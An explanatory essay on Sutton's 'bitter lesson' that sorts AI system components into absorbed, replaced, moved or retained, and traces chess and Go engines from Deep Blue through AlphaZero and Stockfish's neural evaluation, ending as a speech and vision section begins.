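# Scaling and the bitter lesson: which parts of earlier AI systems were absorbed by larger models and which were replaced by new methods

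## The bitter lesson and four things that can happen to a component

The bitter lesson is the thesis that, over the long run, general methods that can use more and more computation outperform methods built on human knowledge of a particular task by a wide margin. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, best known for work on reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and reward), drew it from seventy years of artificial intelligence (AI) research on problems such as chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) called the lesson bitter because these general methods kept outperforming the approach researchers preferred, which was building machines to work the way they believed their own minds worked.

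"The Bitter Lesson" is about a thousand words long and mostly compares whole AI systems, but these systems are made of components, each designed by people to do one job. An old translation program might contain a dictionary, a parser that works out the grammar of a sentence and a routine that reorders the words. A present-day coding assistant has a language model surrounded by ordinary software. Saying only that scale won or did not win is too coarse to describe what happens to these components. When a newer system beats an older one, some components disappear because training now produces their contents, some are replaced by a better invention, and some remain, largely unnoticed, inside the newer system.

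### Networks, training and compute

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that takes in numbers representing, for example, the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, passes them through many layers of simple units, and outputs other numbers. Each connection between two units has a strength, called its weight, and together the weights determine what the network does. People choose how the units are laid out, but they don't choose the weights.

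Training sets the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how, when the network makes a mistake on an example, an algorithm adjusts the strength of various connections to improve performance. After a great many such adjustments, the layers respond to useful patterns. In an image network, the early layers may come to detect edges, and the deeper ones faces. Programmers used to write edge detectors by hand, so this is a small case of training taking over a component's job.

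A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it. The first stage, pretraining, uses billions or trillions of examples and, according to Bengio and colleagues, runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Researchers judge the result by its pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Developers then refine the model in shorter stages, using selected examples and rewards for good answers.

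Compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train or run a system. A developer can use more compute in training by enlarging the network or supplying more examples, and more after training by letting the system work longer on each answer.

A scaling law is a formula fitted to measurements of error against training compute, which often lie close to a smooth curve. Usually, error is proportional to compute raised to a small negative power. If that power is -0.1, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the error, and halving the error takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the compute. Real exponents are about this size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted an exponent of -0.093 for small versions of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They first subtracted a fixed amount of error, 1.9 in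 their units, that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable.

Designers can also build knowledge into a network's structure. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detector all over an image, because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Some networks that take sets as input ignore the order of the items, because a set has no order. A fact about the task that designers fix in this way before training is called a built-in assumption, or inductive bias. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers on specialised and general models, uses the no-free-lunch theorem to explain why no design avoids such assumptions. Under this theorem, a learning algorithm that assumes nothing about the source of its data cannot outperform all others across all possible tasks. Generality is therefore a matter of degree, and a Transformer still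 makes some assumptions about images, though fewer than a convolutional network does.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton's argument starts from the cost of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. This trend generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Massively more compute becomes available in only slightly more time than a typical research project takes, and methods that can't use it fall behind those that can. Most researchers nevertheless work as though their compute will stay constant. If it did, they would be right to rely on human knowledge, because that would be one of the only ways left to improve performance.

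The argument rests on four examples. In chess, a machine defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by massive, deep search on special hardware, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course some twenty years later, with learning from self-play alongside search. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, statistical systems outdid systems that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning has since come to rely even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed features such as edges and cylinders with neural networks.

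Sutton sees the same pattern in these cases. Researchers try to build their knowledge into the program, which always helps in the short term and which they find satisfying. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold back further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning.

Search here means trying many possibilities, such as continuations of a game, and keeping the best. Learning means adjusting a program based on data or experience, as training adjusts weights. Sutton singles out these two methods because they seem to keep improving however much compute becomes available.

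The argument depends mostly on the claim that gains from built-in knowledge level off. Sutton gives two reasons why knowledge that helps at first can later get in the way. First, researchers who spend time encoding knowledge have less time for methods that scale, and they become committed to the approach they have invested in. Second, human knowledge tends to complicate programs in ways that leave them less able to benefit from extra compute. Experiments can test the second reason, but the first is sociological and could be true even where the second is false.

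Sutton ends the essay by advising researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about the contents of minds, such as space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. He regards these contents as irredeemably complex, and as part of an outside world whose complexity has no end. He argues that researchers should build in only "meta-methods", procedures that can find and capture this complexity. In chess, for example, a meta-method would find good openings by playing millions of games instead of relying on a table written by an expert.

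This advice is stricter than the history that precedes it. In Sutton's account, the winning vision networks still use convolution and certain kinds of invariance, which are assumptions about space and symmetry. A few paragraphs later, he lists space and symmetry among the things to leave out. One can reconcile the two passages by reading the list as advice to build in less than one is inclined to, but the essay doesn't say how much less.

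### What the lesson does not claim

The essay does not imply that a bigger computer is enough. People had to invent the procedures for search and learning, and in the passage on speech, Sutton attributes the outcome both to abundant computation and to the discovery of a way to use it. In ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Anna Rogers calls the slogan that scale is all you need the "hard" reading of the lesson. On the "soft" reading, computation has merely tended to beat human knowledge. Sutton has since left open whether language models are an instance of the lesson at all, given how much human knowledge their training text contains.

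Sutton grants that human knowledge always helps in the short term, and even that the two strategies "need not run counter to each other", though in practice they tend to. Michael Nielsen, in rough notes on the essay, objects that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, which doesn't help someone who must choose a method for the next five or ten. His example, which Sutton also uses, is Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov. It combined massive search with a great deal of expert chess knowledge. Nielsen guesses, while saying he has no evidence, that a 1997 version of AlphaZero, the later program that taught itself chess from the rules alone, would have lost to it badly. If he is right, the hybrid was the right choice in 1997 even though it was the wrong one twenty years later, and building Deep Blue was consistent with fully accepting the bitter lesson.

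A narrow program with few hand-written parts is consistent with Sutton's bitter lesson. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the lesson but distinguishes knowing about a domain from specialising in it. As compute grows, the builders of a system that predicts how proteins fold will need to know less about proteins, but the system will still do better if it works only on proteins. A counterexample to the lesson would be a hand-written part that kept improving the system's results as compute grew.

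### Absorbed, replaced, moved, retained

Four things can happen to a component. It is absorbed if a general model has learned to do its job without anyone writing that part by hand. It is replaced if a different method that people had to invent now does the job, and enlarging the old system would not have been enough. The human knowledge in a component has moved if the system still depends on it but now gets it through training data, rewards or outside tools. A component is retained if people still design it by hand and removing it still lowers performance.

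Suppose a company filters its email with a list of suspicious phrases that its staff keep up to date. It then hands the reading of messages to a language model, which recognises a fraudulent offer in any wording. The model has absorbed that job, and nobody maintains the list any more. The old list also caught some forged messages by their clumsy style. A new method, cryptographic signatures, has replaced it for that purpose by establishing which server sent a message, which no list of phrases could do. The staff who used to write phrases now mark sample messages as fraudulent or harmless, and the company trains the model on the result, so their knowledge has moved into data. The company has retained a short table of blocked addresses because the filter lets more bad mail through without it.

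The phrase list alone had three of the four outcomes. Components often have more than one, so two questions about any change need separate answers: whether people or training now set the part's contents, and whether the change required a new method or only a larger run of an existing one.

Whether training takes over a component's contents and whether scale caused the change are separate questions. When Transformers replaced LSTMs, an older kind of language network, training set the weights before and after. The improvement came from a new design, and a larger LSTM was a poor substitute for it. In other fields, people still write the contents, and progress also comes from new methods. Nielsen's example is factoring whole numbers, where better algorithms, developed through human understanding, have brought far greater gains than Moore's law. People who invoke the bitter lesson usually have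 a narrower pattern in mind, in which training takes over the contents and only a bigger training run was necessary.

Where knowledge has moved into a model's weights, training sets its contents, but people still choose the training data. Rezaee finds that specialisation also moved rather than disappeared in work on proteins, tables and chemistry. Researchers first tried language-style representations, found them insufficient, and then put structural parts back elsewhere. Rezaee screened the papers alone, so the selection is open to question, but the sorting of claims does not depend on that selection. In ordinary speech, "replacement" covers three different cases. A general model may reproduce a specialised system's outputs without performing the same computation, or it may match the system's accuracy but be less robust. It may also call the system as a tool, as a chatbot calls a calculator,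 in which case it has not absorbed any arithmetic.

### Removing a component and adding compute

The basic tool for telling the outcomes apart is the ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove one component, or replace it with a simpler one, and measure the loss in performance. An ablation at a single compute budget shows only whether the component helps now, and Sutton concedes that it can. The bitter lesson is about what happens later, so researchers also need to raise the compute of both versions and see whether the gap closes.

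If the gap closes without a change in method, the general model has absorbed the component's job. If the gap stays open at every budget, there is reason to keep the component. If the gap closes only after people supply new examples, rewards or tools, the component's knowledge has moved into them. If the old system could not match a newly invented one at any scale, the new system has replaced it.

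Both versions in an ablation deserve equally careful tuning, because a gap between them may reflect how long people have spent tuning each one. Gundlach and colleagues point to work that found only a very small difference between two training algorithms for Transformers, the simple SGD and the more elaborate Adam, once SGD had the right settings. Researchers had long believed that SGD was inherently worse for Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues add that years of effort went into finding the best way to scale Transformers, while very little of the literature deals with scaling the LSTM.

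Invented numbers show what such a test can reveal. Let C be compute in multiples of a starting budget, so that C = 1 is the budget at the outset. A hand-built system has the error 2 + 5C^-0.1. A general system, which learns nearly everything from data, has the error 10C^-0.1. Because its designers supplied so much, the hand-built system has only 5 units of error left for compute to work on, where the general one has 10. The price is the fixed 2. Some of what the designers supplied is wrong or too simple, and no amount of compute corrects it. (This 2 differs in kind from the 1.9 that Gundlach and colleagues subtracted, which lies in the data and binds every model alike.)

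At C = 1 the hand-built system has the lower error, 7 against 10 for the general system. The two errors are equal, at 4, when 2 + 5C^-0.1 = 10C^-0.1, which gives C^-0.1 = 0.4 and C = 2.5^10, or about 9,500. At C = 1,000,000 the general system has the lower error, about 2.5 against 3.3. The table lists these invented errors and those of two improved general systems, which are explained later.

| Compute C | Hand-built: 2 + 5C^-0.1 | General: 10C^-0.1 | General with a constant saving: 8C^-0.1 | General with a better exponent: 10C^-0.12 |
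|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Differences in error are hard to compare across tasks, so researchers often convert them into compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced the compute-equivalent gain for this purpose in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). To calculate it, researchers measure a system's performance with and without an improvement at the same compute C, then estimate the compute C' that the unimproved system would need to match the better result. The gain is C'/C, so an improvement that helps as much as using five times the compute has a gain of 5.

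In the invented example, human knowledge has a gain of about 35 at C = 1, since the general system would need (10/7)^10 times the budget to reduce its error to 7. The gain shrinks to about 7.5 by C = 100 and to 1 where the error curves cross. At C = 1,000,000 it is roughly one thirteenth, meaning the general system could reach the hand-built system's error with a thirteenth of the compute, so the knowledge now hurts performance. Past C = 5^10, about 9.8 million, the general system's error drops below 2. The hand-built system cannot reach that error at any budget, so the difference can't be stated as a finite amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues note the same edge case in their formal definition, for algorithms whose performance plateaus.

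The time until the crossing depends on how fast compute budgets grow. If they double every two years, it takes about 26 years, most of a research career. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the budgets of notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year, which would shorten the wait to about 6.5 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates fivefold annual growth for frontier language models since 2020, which would shorten it to 5.7 years.

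Cheaper hardware accounts for only part of this growth. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen about 1.49-fold a year since 2023, while the cost of training runs has risen 3.5-fold a year. Someone who kept spending flat would have to wait about 23 years for better chips to bring the same crossing. Sutton gave the falling cost of computation as the ultimate reason for the lesson, but in recent years higher spending has brought on its effects much faster. A university group with a fixed budget may therefore be right to keep using hand-built parts that a large company has dropped.

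The date is also very sensitive to the shape of the curves. Halving the hand-built system's fixed error from 2 to 1 moves the crossing from C = 9,500 to C = 9.8 million, which takes more than 11 years to reach instead of 6.5 at 4.1-fold annual growth. No one running the experiment at C = 1 could tell the two cases apart with confidence, because the fixed error is hardest to see when the rest of the error is large. So the vagueness of "ultimately" that Nielsen complains about is partly inherent in the subject, since two people can agree that the curves will cross but disagree by decades about when.

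Crossings also occur in practice. Developers commonly filter training text with rules or small models that discard poor documents, and such a filter is a component containing human judgements of quality. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from August 2026, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that filtering improves results at small budgets but becomes less useful as compute rises, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten network designs and found that the best performer at one scale is not always the best at another.

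Many components behave differently from the hand-built system in the example. Suppose that one of them lowers the general system's error from 10C^-0.1 to 8C^-0.1. To match this, the plain system needs (10/8)^10, or about 9.3, times as much compute at any value of C. The gap in error narrows as both errors fall, but the component never becomes a hindrance. With compute budgets growing 4.1-fold a year, it is worth a permanent lead of about 19 months. The bitter lesson applies to components that impose a ceiling, which this one does not, so anyone who dropped it because of the lesson would use about nine times as much compute to reach every later result.

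A component may also improve the exponent. If the error becomes 10C^-0.12, there is no benefit at C = 1, but the gain grows with compute, to about 4 at C = 1,000 and about 16 at C = 1,000,000. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calls such advances compute-dependent and notes that some of them do little, or even harm, at the original budget. Small experiments can therefore mislead researchers into discarding these advances, or into adopting the hand-built system in the example, whose advantage is greatest when compute is scarce.

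Components that improve an exponent can contain human knowledge of the task, and these are the most direct challenge to Sutton's advice. The best-studied case is symmetry, which Sutton would leave out. A network is equivariant if rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. Designers can build this property in or leave the network to learn it in training. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) studies networks that predict the forces between atoms, and finds that designs with more built-in symmetry have better exponents, so that equivariance "matters even more as we scale". It also acknowledges that networks without built-in symmetry have done well in protein folding and several related problems when they had enough compute.

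Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, ran something close to the removal test on a simpler problem, the motion of colliding rigid bodies. The equivariant networks needed fewer examples, but the plain networks could catch up if they trained for long enough on rotated copies of the data, which moved the knowledge from the design into the training set. With equal compute, however, the equivariant networks did better at every budget tested. Whether the gap closes can therefore depend on which quantity the experimenter holds fixed, the number of examples or the number of operations. A defender of Sutton can still reply that the plain networks might overtake the equivariant ones beyond the largest budget in the study. No finite experiment can exclude that, but the reply is weak without some sign that the equivariant networks' advantage shrinks as compute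 grows.

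## Chess and Go: evaluation rules, human games and search

Board games offer a longer record than any single experiment of how built-in knowledge compares with compute. People have written chess programs since the 1950s, and for most of that time the Elo scale has measured the strength of both human and computer players. A player rated 100 Elo above an opponent can expect about 64% of the points in a long match, and one rated 400 Elo above about 91%. Ratings depend on who plays whom, so figures from different tournaments are only roughly comparable.

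### How a chess program chooses a move

A chess program builds a tree of possible continuations by trying each legal move from the current position, then each reply, and so on. It can rarely search to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth, counted in plies (moves by one side), and scores the positions there with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates who is winning and by how much.

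The program then works backwards. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The replies to A leave White one pawn behind or three ahead, and the replies to B leave White level or one pawn ahead. Black will choose the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth -1 and B is worth 0. White should therefore play B, even though A could lead to the best outcome. The program repeats this step at each level of the tree until it reaches the root, which is the current position.

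Alpha-beta search avoids much of this work without changing the result. If the program has already calculated that B is worth 0 and then finds one reply to A that leaves White a pawn down, it can skip the other replies to A, because A must be worse than B.

The search tree grows very quickly with depth. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives an example in which ten possible moves per ply produce 10,000 positions after four plies and a million after six. Programmers can improve the evaluation function instead of searching deeper, but a more elaborate formula takes longer to calculate, so the program cannot search as deeply in the same time.

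### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue largely avoided that trade-off by calculating its evaluation function in hardware. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu built the machine, a 30-processor computer with 480 special chess chips, and describe it in *Deep Blue* (2001). In its longer searches during the 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, it examined an average of 126 million positions per second. In three minutes it could search every line of play to a depth of about 12 plies, and it followed some lines far deeper.

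The evaluation function added up the values of about 8,000 features, the large majority of which people wrote and tuned by hand. Some were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square, but others were intricate. For example, the value of a rook on a file (a column of the board) depended on whether an enemy pawn stood there, what guarded that pawn, how near the file was to the centre and where the two kings had castled. If the rook's own pawn could capture an enemy pawn, the program treated the rook's pawn as half transparent, a detail that Campbell and colleagues consider critical to the second game of the match.

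Four grandmasters prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions. Outside the book, a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games gave small bonuses to moves that strong players had favoured. Databases supplied the correct result for every position with five or fewer pieces, though they played no critical part in the match.

The team also built human judgement into the search. They gave credit to forcing moves, such as checks that leave only one sensible answer, and the program extended a line once that line had collected enough credit. This selective search reduced the uniform depth by about two plies, which the team accepted because strong human players calculate a few lines very deeply.

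Sutton attributes Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov to massive, deep search, but the team's account gives more weight to knowledge. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996, its builders judged the search acceptable and spent the vast majority of their time before the rematch on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. They also more than doubled the number of chips, and each new chip was faster. Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5. Both knowledge and compute had increased, and six games are too few to separate their effects.

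Learning had already improved on the experts' hand-tuned weights in one small part of the program, the scoring of pawns that shelter a king. An automated tool compared the moves the evaluation function rated highest with example moves and showed that these weights were systematically too low. The team raised them before the rematch.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Programmers could not write a good evaluation function for Go. According to the game reinforcement learning textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), "no scientist was able to find successful heuristics" for it. DeepMind solved the problem with a learned evaluation function, then removed human contributions one by one over four programs between 2016 and 2019.

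AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, used Monte Carlo tree search with one network that suggested moves and another that estimated the chance of winning. Each simulation follows the most promising line so far, evaluates a new position at the end, and updates the average value of each move in the line, so the search gradually concentrates on good moves. The network that suggested moves first learned from the games of strong human players. Its inputs included hand-designed features, such as the number of free points next to a group of stones.

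AlphaGo Zero (2017) dropped the human games and nearly all of the features. Its input was only the current and past positions of the stones, and it learned by playing against itself. The method works because a search guided by a network usually finds better moves than the network alone. Training adjusts the network to match the moves chosen by the search and to predict the winner, and the improved network then guides a better search.

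AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better but lost to the self-taught one. Removing the human games therefore made the program stronger, but this required a new training procedure and millions of games of self-play, so a larger AlphaGo copying the same experts would not have been equivalent. Thompson and colleagues list AlphaGo Zero at 5,135 Elo, against about 3,800 for the best human player.

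AlphaZero, also from 2017, used one design for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). A Go position is equally good for a player after the board is rotated or reflected, and AlphaGo Zero used this symmetry to get eight training examples from each position. Chess and shogi lack the symmetry, so AlphaZero did not use it. AlphaZero still slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero at Go, according to *Learning to Play*. The built-in symmetry was therefore dispensable here, unlike in the physics experiments of Brehmer and colleagues. However, this comparison isolates the effect of symmetry less well than theirs, because the two Go programs also differed in how they trained.

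AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then the leading conventional chess program, while examining far fewer positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero searched more selectively but did not necessarily do less arithmetic, because each pass through its network took far more computation than one of Stockfish's evaluations.

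MuZero (2019) kept the tree search used by the other three programs but removed the game rules from it. AlphaZero's search needs a hand-written simulator to work out which position follows each move, while MuZero's search uses a network that learns to predict the consequences of moves. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and also learned Atari video games, for which it had no simulator. In the board games, it still relied on the real rules to list the legal moves in the actual position and to decide who had won each training game.

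### Stockfish's evaluation

Stockfish is a free chess program developed by volunteers. In early 2020 it still used an evaluation function that experts had written by hand. The Chessprogramming wiki lists its terms, which covered pawn structure, king safety, piece mobility and other concepts. Contributors tested each proposed change by having two versions of the program play thousands of games on donated computers, and they used the results to decide which parts of the function to keep.

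On 6 August 2020, the Stockfish project added a small neural network as an alternative way to score positions. In its first large tests, the network raised Stockfish's rating by about 93 Elo over 60,000 games and by about 89 over another 40,000 with more processors per player. The network's inputs were basic facts such as which piece stood where.

An ordinary network would have been too slow for a program that scores millions of positions per second. The new design, which shogi programmers had invented, is faster because a move changes only one or two pieces. The program keeps the sums from the network's first layer and adjusts them after each move instead of recalculating them from scratch. When developers later switched off these adjustments, the program lost almost half its speed and about 68 Elo, according to Stockfish's *Useful data*. The program still typically searches only about half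 as many positions per second as it did with the old formula, but its better judgement of each position more than makes up for this. The contents of the evaluation now come from training, but people first had to invent a network that was fast enough.

The program kept the old formula for a time. Later in August 2020, a contributor changed it to use the network only when the two sides' pieces were fairly balanced, and the formula otherwise. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, this made the program up to 10% faster and gained about 20 Elo. When one side is a queen ahead, a rough evaluation is good enough, and calculating it quickly leaves more time for search.

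In July 2023, the developers deleted the formula, which made up roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code. They had kept it partly because they hoped it would lead to new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but it did not. In three tests of 100,000 games each, the deletion lowered Stockfish's rating by 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo, with margins of error of about 1, according to the note on the change in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*.

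Stockfish's documentation, *Syzygy tablebases*, reports that a program using only the hand-written evaluation formula was about 250 Elo weaker than one using only the network. The loss of 2 Elo measures what the formula still added to a program that already had the network. The 250 Elo gap is this large partly because the developers froze the formula in 2020, when the gap was about 90 Elo, and kept improving the network.

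Much of the formula's knowledge had meanwhile moved into training data. The first networks learned from the scores of millions of positions, and Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, note that these scores came from an earlier Stockfish that used human chess heuristics. A network trained this way can become better than the formula, because each score came from a search of moderate depth that applied the formula to many positions several moves later. The network learned to estimate the result of that search in one step.

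The source of the training scores has since changed too. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, can train on over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method and learns from self-play. Grandmasters' ideas about king safety, which people first wrote as code and then passed on through training scores, now have little way to influence the program.

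A network also replaced the formula in its last use, scoring lopsided positions quickly. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the formula, introduced a second, smaller network for such positions. The developers removed that network in version 19, also from 2026, and report that the engine plays better in positions where it had done badly.

### Chess without search

A large enough network might make search unnecessary if it can learn to predict the results that a formula and a search produce together. Ruoss and colleagues tested this with Transformers of up to 270 million weights. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in every position for 0.05 seconds each. This produced about 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a move, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days.

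The network receives a position and a move, and predicts Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances as one of 128 equal ranges. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the one with the highest expected value, without examining the opponent's possible replies. It can't rely on memorized positions, because almost every game soon reaches one that was not in the training data, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions in the tests appeared there.

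| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million weights | None | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million weights | None | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million weights | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value network only | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
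| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

The largest Transformer also reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because people resign lost positions that programs would keep playing, and because programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

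The network has absorbed a large part of what Stockfish's search does, but it remains 412 Elo behind the version of Stockfish it was trained to imitate. Increasing its size from 136 to 270 million weights added 40 Elo. If every further doubling added as much, the network would need about ten more to match Stockfish, which would make it roughly a thousand times as large. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether scaling would close the gap or whether another invention is needed. They also think a network trained this way is unlikely to become much stronger than the engine it imitates.

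The effect of search is clearer in the Leela results, because the same program plays with and without it. With 400 simulations per move, Leela is 440 Elo stronger than its value network alone, and AlphaZero gains 478. A search can also run longer without new training. Stockfish 16 is 224 Elo stronger when it spends 1.5 seconds on the position as a whole than when it divides about the same time equally among the legal moves.

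The programs without search still had some help. The value networks scored the position after each legal move, which amounts to looking one ply ahead. The Transformer sometimes played aimlessly in winning positions, because several moves looked equally certain to win and it kept no record of a plan between moves. So when its five best moves all had predicted winning chances above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played Stockfish's top choice among them. It also used a hand-written check for draws by repetition.

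A change of design led to stronger play without search. The model in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) has 243 million weights and reached 2385 Elo on the same scale with about 60% of the compute per move. A version that runs the network only once per move reached 2347 with about a thirtieth of the compute. Monroe and Chalmers trained on self-play games, so the design may not account for the whole improvement.

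Their main change was to how a Transformer represents the distance between squares. Many encodings made for language are based on the assumption that nearby items matter most to each other, but a bishop in one corner can attack the opposite corner. Monroe and Chalmers gave the network adjustable numbers for each pair of squares and let training set them. In small models, this improved move prediction by 1.83 percentage points over the simplest encoding, while doubling the model's size improved it by about 1.5. They conclude that domain-specific improvements can largely replace scale. However, the encoding doesn't specify how any piece moves. The network learned that in training, and most of its attention heads (the parts that relate squares to each other) each came to follow the moves of one kind of piece.

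A better evaluation can detect something that a long search misses. In one game against Leela, Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and rated its position as easily winning. Leela had built a fortress, a defence that the opponent can never break, and the game was a draw. Monroe and Chalmers' network, without any search, assigned a draw a probability of 76%.

### What people still write by hand

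Stockfish 19 still uses alpha-beta search, with many hand-written rules about which moves to examine first, which lines to extend and which to abandon early. In January 2020, developers measured how much such rules added to the engine's strength by removing them one at a time. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231* (2020) records that the rules for discarding moves near the ends of the tree added about 200 Elo. Futility pruning, which stops the search of a line when the score is so one-sided that a few more plies are unlikely to matter, added about 50.

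Those measurements are older than the network, and such values can change. About a year and a half earlier, futility pruning had been worth about 30 Elo. Only the numerical margins in its code had changed since then, and the developers attributed the increase to changes elsewhere in the search. An ablation measures a component's value within one version of a program, and the separate effects of removing several components may not add up to the effect of removing them together.

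People also still choose the network's inputs. Stockfish 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and version 19 removed the redundant ones and added inputs for pairs of pawns. Deep Blue's chips also recognised threatened pieces and pawn formations, but its builders had to decide how much each should count, which Stockfish's network now learns in training. A bigger network could work out the threats from the positions of the pieces, but Stockfish's has to be fast enough for a program that can search over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware. Each release gained up to about 45 Elo over the previous one, though nobody has published how much of this came from the new inputs.

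Endgame tables, which list the correct result for every position with few pieces, add much less to Stockfish's playing strength than they once did. A computer produces them by exhaustive calculation. The six-piece tables added about 16 Elo to Stockfish 11, the last release before the program adopted a neural network, and 2.7 to Stockfish 15. In a 50,000-game test of version 17.1, reproduced in Uski's *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, they added about 1, which is less than the margin of error. Stockfish's evaluation and search together now find nearly all the moves that the tables would supply. The tables are still useful to anyone who wants to know a position's result for certain.

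### More compute or better programs

Thompson and colleagues tried to measure how much of the progress in these games goes with compute. For chess, they collected 31 programs from 1957 to 2019 and fitted the line Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log10(compute). Ten times the compute therefore goes with 242 more Elo, and differences in compute explain 88% of the variation in strength. For Go, with 104 programs, the gain is 246 Elo and the share is 49%. (The shares for weather and protein prediction are mostly closer to the one for chess.)

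The fitted slopes are nearly the same in the two games, but programs lie much further from the line in Go, typically by about 396 Elo compared with 180 in chess. At these slopes, a program that far above the line plays as well as one on the line with 5.6 times the compute in chess, or 40 times in Go. Go programs improved abruptly when new methods appeared, first Monte Carlo tree search in 2006 and then AlphaGo's networks.

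Experiments confirm that more compute makes a given program stronger. In one of Stockfish's own tests, eight times the thinking time added 218 Elo, or about 240 per tenfold increase. The close match with the fitted line is partly coincidence, since the same eightfold increase added about 390 Elo in much faster games.

*Measuring hardware overhang*, a post from August 2020, instead holds the computer fixed and changes the program. The post used Stockfish 8, which still had a hand-written evaluation, and imitated slower machines by limiting how many positions it could search. Games against older programs linked the results to known ratings. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level, 2850 Elo, at the speed of a 486 processor from 1994, a common desktop chip. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to reach that level in 1997. The follow-up post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates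 that Stockfish 8 would have played at about 3,000 Elo on an ordinary PC from 1997.

The test has weaknesses. Nobody ran the program on a real 486, the simulation allowed more memory than a 486 would have had, and the conversion between old and new ratings is approximate. But the estimated reduction in compute is a factor of 100 to 1,000, so it would still be large even if the estimate were off by a sizeable amount.

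Both results can be true because compute and programs improved over the same decades. The compute used by chess programs grew by 38% a year, or about tenfold every seven years, and the line that Thompson and colleagues fitted has no separate term for the year. The 242 Elo therefore includes any gains from programmers' discoveries during those seven years. The 88% measures how closely strength followed compute. It would be just as high if half of the improvement had come from better search rules that arrived at a steady rate.

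Better programs can also make extra compute more useful. Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as much thinking time to match Stockfish 17 in fast games, and about 16 times as much in games six times longer. The newer version's compute-equivalent gain therefore rises with the compute budget.

The old-hardware test also shows that whether a hand-built or a general system plays better can depend on the available compute. At low speeds, Leela did worse than the hand-written Stockfish 8, needing about twice the compute to reach 3,000 Elo. The hand-written evaluation was therefore the better choice for a 1990s PC, but on modern hardware, programs with neural networks can beat the classical ones.

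A 486 could have run Stockfish 8 in 1994, but the program would have been hard to develop then. Its developers used thousands of test games to decide which small changes to keep. A test of 20,000 games, with about 16 seconds per player in each game, takes one modern processor core about a week. On a machine a thousand times slower, the same test would take about 20 years.

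## Speech and vision: hand-designed features

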